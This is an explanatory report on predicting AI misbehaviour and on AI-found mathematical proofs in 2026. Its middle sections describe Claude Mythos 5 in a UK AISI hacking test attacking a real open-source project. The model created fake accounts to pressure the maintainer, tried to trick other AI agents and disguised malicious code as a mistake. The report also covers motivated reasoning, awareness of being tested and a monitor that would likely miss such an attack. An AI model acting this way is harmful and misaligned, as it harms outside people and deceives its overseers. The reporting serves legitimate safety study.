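They tried this on harmless-looking text that secretly favoured a certain animal, person or place. A search for keywords and a check by GPT-4o both found nothing. The new method did better, with mixed results for the model Qwen3-14B:

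| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method forecast the first two well, greatly underestimated the third, and got the direction of the fourth wrong. The researchers also chose the value of α that gave the best result, so a forecast made without knowing the outcome might be worse.

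Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran a larger test with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as flattery or deception, significantly more common. When the correct answer was yes in half of the test cases, Claude Fable 5 got 51.0% right and GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8%, about what random guessing would score.

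A purpose-built forecaster got 69.7% of its predictions right. An AI model reads the dataset and rates how strongly it encourages each kind of misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines each rating with how common that misbehaviour was in earlier experiments and how prone the model being trained already is to it. Given one case where the misbehaviour increased and one where it did not, the forecaster assigns the higher probability to the case with the increase about 80% of the time.

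Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on datasets and models that it had not seen, including the five strongest models in the study. But the strongest of these were well behind today's leading models, each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and the tests used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real behaviour. The forecaster also can't estimate the probability of a misbehaviour until someone names it. In 2024, a company could have asked about deception, but it probably would not have thought to ask whether a model would want to invite Nazis to dinner.

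### What the explanation can predict

Emergent misalignment was hard to foresee but fairly easy to understand afterwards, so it is weak evidence that more capable systems will make choices people cannot understand. The explanation relies on the ordinary idea that someone who would trick a beginner may be dishonest in other ways too. The model takes this much further than a person would, since most careless or dishonest programmers do not admire Hitler. It behaves more like a comic-book villain, which fits the idea that it learned the character from text.

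Evans thinks that today's models do little planning or acting except through such characters. If he is right, someone who can identify a model's character should be able to predict many of its choices in untested situations. Chen and colleagues' results give this view some support. Their forecaster relies mainly on how strongly a dataset pushes the model towards its most likely form of misbehaviour, whatever that form is. This should work if a broadly bad character is responsible for the misbehaviour.

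But knowing about characters did not prevent later surprises. Evans's group trained a model on about 200 bird names that had gone out of use since the 19th century, and it began to behave as if it lived in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. They discovered this by accident too, and they don't yet know why it happens in only some models. Jose and Stastny already knew about emergent misalignment when their 56,000 documents made it worse.

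The explanation also covers only choices that come from a character. Evans suspects that a model's drive to get high scores may lie partly outside the character it plays. A superintelligence trained more on scores and less on human writing might have more of this drive, and knowing its character would then be less useful for predicting what it would do. The character may also be hard to choose, because there is little writing about AI systems that are both extremely capable and reliably helpful. Much of the writing about extremely capable AI is science fiction, in which the AI often turns against people.

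## A test agent that attacked a real software project

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing its hacking skills. The model had received only its developer's ordinary training, whereas Betley's group had to train a model on bad examples before it turned hostile. AISI and Anthropic have since investigated why Mythos 5 attacked the project.

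### The test and the attack

The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that AISI deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and that the safeguards against hacking were off. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, so it had no apparent solution.

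Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software in the hope that the real target will install it. It picked an open-source project unrelated to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. Semafor's *anthropic openai models attempt to fool humans* adds that Mythos 5 later passed the code off as an innocent mistake. The maintainer did not accept the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

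AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and reviewed 122 test runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

### What the testers had expected

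UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records that, a week before AISI detected the incident, it had already reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations. But Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the agents misbehaved "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

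Anthropic's tests had not given much warning either. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, but in AISI's later simulations, Mythos 5 attempted this kind of attack far more often than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models broke into real systems after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. One of these, in January 2026, was an earlier warning, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four.

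### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers used the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code:

1. They replaced words that wrongly described real people as simulated, such as "personas".
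2. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the responses to its actions.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

They ran each model 225 times, 25 times with no clarifications and 25 times with each even number of clarifications from 2 to 16. A run counted as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

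After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it attacked in all 25 runs.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%), down from 100%, whereas facts about the victim had made no measurable difference. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would normally come from the developer or user, and a model might take it more seriously from them than from its own notes.

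### Stated judgement and conduct

Once the summary contained several clarifications, anyone using Mythos 5's answers to predict its conduct would usually have been wrong. However, the researchers asked the model to judge the attack, not to predict what it would do. It might have answered differently if asked for a prediction, but Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it adds, which is a reason not to count on that.

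When the researchers also repeated their questions after every turn of an attack, Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated, even though its summary contained all 16 clarifications. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed during these 25 runs. It found evidence in 18 runs that the maintainer had no link to the test, and evidence of a link in only one.

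OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch. The newer Opus 5.5 said that the attack would be harmful, and it never attacked.

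### Explanations for the attack

Mythos 5 may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the test, because security challenges often include invented people and this one offered no other obvious way in. But Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that agents sometimes went straight to a harmful method even though they had instructions for the intended one.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification in models' answers. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file that the maintainer kept for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the challenge had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign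 that its surroundings were artificial, although it was released in June 2026.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. All the invalid justifications favoured continuing the attack, and they became more common as it went on. Less capable Claude models produced fewer of them, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewards completing tasks, and so favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish. They also suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They had no details of Anthropic's training, so they could not test either idea directly.

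Motivated reasoning cannot explain every attack, because it requires the model to consider the harm and then excuse it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

The replays began with the attack already under way, so they tested whether a model would abandon a plan, not whether it would form one. The tools were also simulated, and a model that realised this would have been right to think that nobody was in danger. But Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9% of runs, which cannot explain an attack rate of 100%.

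Nothing about the attack was alien in the strict sense. Human fraudsters also invent supporters and pretend to have made innocent mistakes, and many people talk themselves into breaking a rule that blocks a goal. Investigators could follow what Mythos 5 did by reading its transcripts. Some of its mistakes were less human, such as doubting, because of the year, that the world was real, but they are easy to understand in a model that learned from older text.

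A familiar motive can still be hard to detect. Anthropic concluded that its automated monitor would probably have missed a similar attack by Mythos 5 in another test, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### Newer models and awareness of tests

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts to solve it.

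| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
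| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be impractical, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. OpenAI's two later models attacked more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when its long reasoning used up the available space.

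Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but they also became much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of tests explains the improvement. AISI cannot tell from its data which is right. Tests that models could not recognise would help, but they are getting harder to build as models improve.

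In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the task's rules, but it might behave differently if it thought real people were involved.

### Consistent and random error

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 original runs and stayed within bounds in the other 34. To predict a model's choices, it helps to know whether it consistently aims at the wrong thing or just behaves erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of error with a standard formula:

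error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose a parcel takes ten days to arrive. A model that always predicts 14 days has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that predicts six days half the time and 14 days the other half is right on average. Its squared error is also 16, but all of it comes from variance.

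Hägele and colleagues gave each question or task to a model at least 30 times and calculated the share of the model's error that came from variance. They used science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3.

In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were still much less consistent, though about as accurate. Raising the limit on reasoning slightly reduced variance's share of the error in most models.

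Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias as the models grew, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors became more random, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As these networks grew, their bias also fell much faster than their variance.

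Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging many answers reduces variance, but an agent usually cannot undo a real-world action and try again.

The attack by Mythos 5 fits this picture only in part, because it was hard to predict whether a run would go wrong but not hard to predict that an attack would continue once it was under way. If an unsanctioned action counts as 1 and its absence as 0, a model that misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs has a bias² of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so variance makes up a fraction 1 − *p* of the error. That share is 79% for the original 43 runs, and a tester who ran the challenge only five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. In the replays with 16 clarifications, the share was zero because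 Mythos 5 attacked every time.

Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had clear right answers and that they saw no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that consistent error would dominate as models improve if there were such a mismatch. An example would be training that rewards finishing a task at others' expense, which AISI suspects is happening.

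## Mathematical proofs found by AI in autumn 2026

While AISI was investigating Mythos 5, other AI models were settling some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Several of the proofs are hard to follow, even for specialists who have spent their careers on these problems, but a computer can check them.

| Date in 2026 | Whose model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI | The Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down |
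| 6 October | OpenAI | 372 results, including the Unique Games conjecture |
| 26 October | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false |
| 20 November | Anthropic | The Riemann hypothesis is true |
| 2 December | Anthropic | The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no |

A proof can surprise specialists by its result or its method. A 2018 post on the blog Computational Complexity observed that complexity theory had seen several surprising proofs in recent decades, such as the proof that computers can quickly tell whether a number is prime, but "the theorems themselves surprised no one." For each new result, it therefore helps to ask whether specialists had expected it to be true and whether they could follow the proof.

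### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A Lean file contains definitions, an exact statement of the theorem and the proof itself. A very short example is:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

Everything before the ":=" states that two whole numbers have the same sum in either order. The rest is the proof, which here points to a fact in Lean's library. Lean accepts a file only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. It checks every line in the same way, including a dull calculation on page 600 that a human referee might skim.

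Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running report on mathematics and AI, describes two ways a file could pass this check without proving what it seems to prove. Lean is a computer program and may contain bugs, so people also run proofs through independently written versions of it. A file can also redefine a familiar word, for example by defining "prime" as any whole number above 1. It can then easily prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, since 8 = 2 + 6 would count. With the usual definition of "prime", that statement is Goldbach's conjecture, which is far harder to prove. A program called a comparator checks that a file has not changed the meaning of its key terms.

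A Lean proof establishes only the statement in the file, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. For example, OpenAI's Lean proof about the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a slightly slower algorithm than its paper describes, although either algorithm would refute the hypothesis. Lean doesn't check the English text, so a paper can be confusing or even wrong when the proof it describes is correct beyond reasonable doubt.

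### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a puzzle about on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. Here is an example with switches A, B and C:

1. A on, B on or C off.
2. A off, B on or C on.
3. A off, B off or C off.

Each rule forbids one of the eight possible settings. Rule 3, for instance, fails only when all three switches are on. The other five settings satisfy all three rules. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting works, and a harder version called #3-SAT is the problem of counting how many do.

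With 100 switches, there are about 10^30 settings, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Better algorithms are much faster. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 whose running time grows roughly like 1.618^*n* for *n* switches, and *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021) lists a later one that takes about 1.308^*n*. For 100 switches, 1.308^*n* is about 460 billion, but every ten additional switches multiply the work by about 15.

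The computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that for some number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables. Researchers might lower the base of the exponential running time from 1.308 to 1.1 or even 1.001, but if ETH is true, there is some number above 1 that no program could beat, including a superintelligent one.

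Many problems in scheduling and chip design can be translated into 3-SAT puzzles and back. Researchers could therefore use ETH to argue that another problem had no fast algorithm, because such an algorithm would also solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published results depend on ETH in this way.

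### What specialists had believed

Specialists generally believed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), with varying confidence. Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed it, were among the least committed. In *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* (2013), they explained that they called it a "hypothesis" rather than a "conjecture" because they were "agnostic about whether it is actually true". Kovacs-Deak, by contrast, wrote that researchers believed 3-SAT requires exponential time.

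Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, had more doubts than most and gave a 20% chance that P = NP in a list of estimates that the blog Computational Complexity discussed in 2018. If P = NP, then 3-SAT has an algorithm far faster than ETH allows, so anyone who accepts that figure must give ETH at least a 20% chance of being false. The blog's author thought the figure was almost 20 points too high, partly because nobody had found a non-trivial algorithm for problems of this kind in general.

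People believed in ETH largely because of what they had tried. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, told their students that understanding this belief required knowing which techniques existed for solving SAT faster. Decades of failure are evidence that a problem is hard, but they also partly reflect which methods people think of.

### The result and the main idea

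On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic released its own refutation later that day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input, after writing 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. OpenAI's manuscript is dated 17 October, and Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent.

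Both algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle in time:

2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))

*C* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) corresponds to ETH's *c*, but it shrinks as *n* grows. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for 2^16 switches, 0.5 for 2^256 and about 0.06 for 2^65,536. It eventually drops below any positive number, so no fixed *c* can work.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's version works. It turns the puzzle into a calculation on a diagram of points, with a line between every two of them. Roughly speaking:

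1. Each point stands for a group of rules. The line between two points carries a string of bits, which gives the positions of the switches that the two groups share.
2. Each point has a table. For every combination of strings on its lines, the table contains 1 if the group's rules hold and 0 if they don't.
3. For every way of filling in all the strings, multiply the matching entries from all the tables, then add up the products. Each setting that satisfies every rule contributes 1, so the total is the number of solutions.

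Doing this directly would take as long as trying every setting, because the two points on each line must have the same string for that line, so the points can't be handled independently. The algorithm replaces many of these checks for matching strings at once with a sum of simpler expressions, some of them subtracted, with exactly the same total. Similarly, 99 × 37 is easier to calculate as 100 × 37 − 37. For each simpler expression, the algorithm can combine the points in an order that takes little computation. It then merges groups of points and repeats the process on the smaller diagram.

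Each level of repetition squares the number of points the method can handle and divides the exponent per bit of string by about √2. After ten levels, a method for 4 points has become a method for 2^2048 points, and the exponent per bit is about 32 times smaller. The running time contains √(log *n*) because squaring the number of points doubles its logarithm, which makes the exponent per bit roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the logarithm.

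Many of the ingredients were already familiar. To treat general puzzles this way, the algorithm must first apply sparsification, a technique that splits a puzzle with many rules into several puzzles with fewer. Impagliazzo and Paturi developed it with Francis Zane around the time the two of them proposed ETH. The smallest versions of Anthropic's construction use the eight-square identity, a 19th-century formula showing that the product of two sums of eight squares is itself a sum of eight squares. Anthropic's paper also cites several works on the octonions, a number system closely related to that formula.

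OpenAI's proof achieves the same running time by a different method. Cook quotes a summary by Shiva Kintali, who says the proof uses sparsification, a limit on how many rules each switch appears in, "spectral replacement" and rational interpolation. Interpolation means recovering an unknown formula from its values at several points, and students learn a simple version at school.

The gravitational-wave detectors that Krenn's program designed had a similar history: physicists knew many of the elements but had never combined them that way. After people had worked with ETH for 27 years, two models found ways around it within about a day of each other. This suggests that a refutation was well within reach of this generation of models, rather than a lucky accident in one run.

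### Puzzles larger than the universe

Neither algorithm will ever solve a real puzzle faster than existing methods. Majdoddin calculated how large a puzzle must be before each algorithm's proven running time beats the best earlier algorithms. The figures are the smallest sizes at which this could happen:

| Algorithm | Kind of puzzle | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | As many rules as switches | 2^33,858 rules |
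| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | As many rules as switches | 2^420 rules |
| Anthropic's | Any 3-SAT puzzle | 2^(2.2 trillion) switches |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | Any 3-SAT puzzle | 2^(8.6 billion) switches |
| OpenAI's, in one version | As many rules as switches | 2^(44 billion) rules |

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, or 2^266, so even the smallest of these puzzles could not be written down. According to Anthropic's paper, its bound for the number of rules beats trying every setting only above about 2^8000 rules. The main version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting for puzzles with up to 2^(10.9 billion) switches.

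Better constants would not help much. Majdoddin, who wrote the paper with Claude's help, argues that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid as Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2^6000 switches.

Specialists were therefore wrong about the hypothesis but right that 3-SAT is very hard. Brunner and colleagues show that most results that depended on ETH still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, if researchers instead assume the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. That hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(*n*^0.99), and the new algorithms are slower than that for large enough *n*. For example, ETH implied that finding a round trip through every point of a flat network takes about 2^(*c*√*n*) steps, and the older hypothesis still rules out doing it in 2^(*n*^0.49).

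The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT creates so many switches that the gain disappears.

### From an unreadable proof to 18 pages

OpenAI asked Williams to organise a check of its result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, and the group produced a clearer one before OpenAI published anything.

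Hexagon, the website that hosts Anthropic's paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts". The label describes how much Anthropic's researchers understood after working with Claude to improve the presentation.

Kintali posted a simplified account of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement. Ryan O'Donnell posted another within two days, and Fortnow recommended it to anyone who wanted to understand the argument. Both aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm, because any running time that eventually beats 2^(*cn*) for every *c* is enough to refute ETH.

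About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released a new 18-page proof, which they describe as "elementary and self-contained" (quoted in Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). They used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into proofs, but they write that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) already cites all three refutations, so specialists are using the result.

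Williams's group still plans a version that people can read in full, with review meetings online before the end of 2026 and in person in 2027. But experts clearly did not need years to find an argument for the result that they could follow. Nobody had used the original proof's approach before, so it meets the first condition for an alien method. It fits the second poorly, because O'Donnell and Kintali could explain versions of it to other specialists within days.

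### The Unique Games proof

OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October. The most discussed was a proof of the Unique Games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

Suppose there is a room full of clocks and a list of rules, each of which fixes the difference between two of them, such as "clock B is three hours ahead of clock A". If all the rules can hold together, finding the right times is easy. Set one clock to any hour and follow the rules from clock to clock. But if 1% of the rules are wrong, following them leads to contradictions, and it is hard to know which rules to drop. The conjecture states, roughly, that if the clocks have enough hours on their dials, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a list in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can. (Like most results of this kind, it assumes that P and NP are different.)

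Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* why this matters. A standard technique called semidefinite programming finds approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, and the conjecture implies that doing even slightly better is as hard as solving 3-SAT.

Before the proof, specialists disagreed about whether the Unique Games Conjecture was true. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Scott Aaronson, had tried to prove it for most of her career and never doubted it, though many of her colleagues did. Some people had warning that a proof was coming. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, heard a rumour of OpenAI's proof on 11 September and at first thought it was a joke. Three computer scientists then hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

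A Lean proof accompanies OpenAI's paper, so the theorem is secure. Moshkovitz read the paper on the evening of its release and sent her impressions to Aaronson. Some of her complaints were about the writing. The paper referred to earlier work without explaining how it overcame known obstacles, many citations were irrelevant, and the important properties of one component were scattered throughout the text. She could find them only by asking OpenAI's Astra to collect them. She thought nobody could read the paper without AI help.

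She also found the central idea strange. Proofs in this area usually encode each possible answer in a long, redundant form so that a few random checks can detect cheating. Specialists know several such codes, including the "long code" and the "short code". OpenAI's proof instead used a new code built through an elaborate recursive construction, which she called "some alien craziness". She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

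Only the second complaint is relevant to whether the method is alien, and a first reading in one evening is not enough to settle that. The construction might have looked sensible in a better-written paper. On 7 October, Aaronson wrote that humans apparently still understood almost none of the 372 proofs.

### Results that specialists did and did not expect

Aaronson's selection from the October release includes both expected and unexpected results. One of the expected results, known as L = BPL, shows that random choices do not help a computer with very little memory solve problems. Specialists had never seriously doubted this, and a group of them had been trying to prove it.

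In another case, specialists had predicted a range for how many fewer pieces of data a quantum computer may need to look at than an ordinary computer that makes random choices. In 1998, researchers knew that in the most extreme case, the ordinary computer needs the quantum computer's number of looks raised to a power between 2 and 6. If the quantum computer needs 100 looks, the ordinary one would need between 10,000 and a trillion. In recent years, researchers had narrowed the power to between 3 and 4, and OpenAI's model found that it is almost exactly 4.

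The unitary synthesis problem, posed by Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg in 2007, is whether a quantum computer could quickly perform any transformation of its quantum bits if it could consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. A quantum transformation involves a huge number of continuous quantities, so it is not obvious that yes-or-no answers would be enough. OpenAI's paper proves that they are, which Aaronson describes as "the opposite of what most of us expected". The paper does not provide an efficient way to construct the table, so nobody can yet use the result to build a faster quantum computer.

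Many researchers suspected that matrices could be multiplied faster than the best earlier method allowed. That method multiplied two *n* by *n* tables of numbers in time proportional to about *n*^2.37. The new algorithm takes time proportional to *n*^2.25 and, according to Aaronson, uses a completely different approach.

The model also found a way to multiply two *n*-digit numbers in *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999 time, slightly beating the *n* log *n* barrier from the 1960s. For numbers with a billion digits, that would save less than one part in a trillion. Like the ETH result, this one has no practical use but matters because it disproves an assumption about what is possible.

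Only some of the 372 results have Lean proofs. The others depend on human readers to find any mistakes, and poor writing slows them down. OpenAI changed its approach for the 26 October announcement. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company calls the new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to lead the work of understanding each result.

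### Fluid flow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. To win a $1 million prize, mathematicians had to prove either that a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or that it can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it.

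The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster recognised the method as his own, at least one human expert could follow it and had considered it worth pursuing, so the proof is poor evidence that AI uses methods alien to humans. The dispute also makes it hard to know how much the agents themselves contributed.

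In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a flow can blow up even without an outside force. Terence Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) that they relied heavily on AI and that their proof, too, has a version that a computer can check.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, equals zero only at points on one straight line, apart from a known series of exceptions. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true because computers had located trillions of zeros, all on that line.

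On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page paper on his website in which he wrote that he believed he had found a proof while working with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to *Transformation*, Alpöge had also tried to get Claude to write it out for human readers, and the attempts came to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

Within hours, Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon University had successfully run the file through Lean. Sutherland then checked it with a different version of Lean, in case the proof depended on a bug. The slower comparator checks for redefined terms were still running that day, and DeDeo said he would be "very surprised" if they found a trick.

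So mathematicians could be sure of the theorem while nobody understood the proof. Maksym Radziwill of New York University objected that a valid arrangement of symbols does not answer the question "why?", and he considers answering it the purpose of mathematics. He also found nonsensical statements in Alpöge's four pages.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI. It proposes a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger claim that covers a large family of similar functions. Brian Conrad had been examining it for months, and Vakil reported that it looked good so far. Other number theorists withheld judgement, partly because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed.

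In the days after the two releases, people therefore had one proof that they trusted but couldn't read. They could read the other, Masullo's manuscript, but didn't yet know whether it was correct. Mathematicians have begun discussing how to translate it into Lean, which would settle the question. If it is correct, unaided people could prove the Riemann hypothesis after all, with an argument that at least a few of them can follow.

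A proof as long as Claude's can still use a method familiar to mathematicians. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand arrangements of regions. No one could check every case by hand, but mathematicians understood the plan. Claude's 17 million lines might likewise contain a simple plan and a huge number of routine cases, or they might depend on ideas that nobody has named. To find out which, someone will have to extract a summary that experts can use, which Claude's 250,000 pages did not provide.

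### Poor writing and unfamiliar ideas

A proof that is hard to read may be badly written, extremely long or built on unfamiliar ideas. Poor writing is the easiest of these problems to fix. If a skilled mathematician can produce a clear account in a few weeks, the writing was probably the main problem. The refutation of ETH passed this test quickly. The Unique Games proof might pass it too, but Moshkovitz's comments suggest that a clear account would still have to introduce a very unusual code.

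AI systems may also write badly because their training or search rewards any proof that Lean accepts, so a confusing proof scores as well as a clear one. Thompson's search similarly produced a circuit that failed in a cold room because its score did not reward stability. Bad exposition would then reflect what the developers measured, and would be weak evidence of how the model thinks.

A drawback of rewriting a proof is that the result may be a different proof. Krenn and colleagues simplified one of their detectors to explain it, which made it half as sensitive. Kintali and O'Donnell made the algorithm somewhat slower so that it was easier to explain, and Mazor and Pass built their own constructions. Specialists who have read these papers understand why ETH is false, but they may not understand every part of what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models wrote, or how the models arrived at it.

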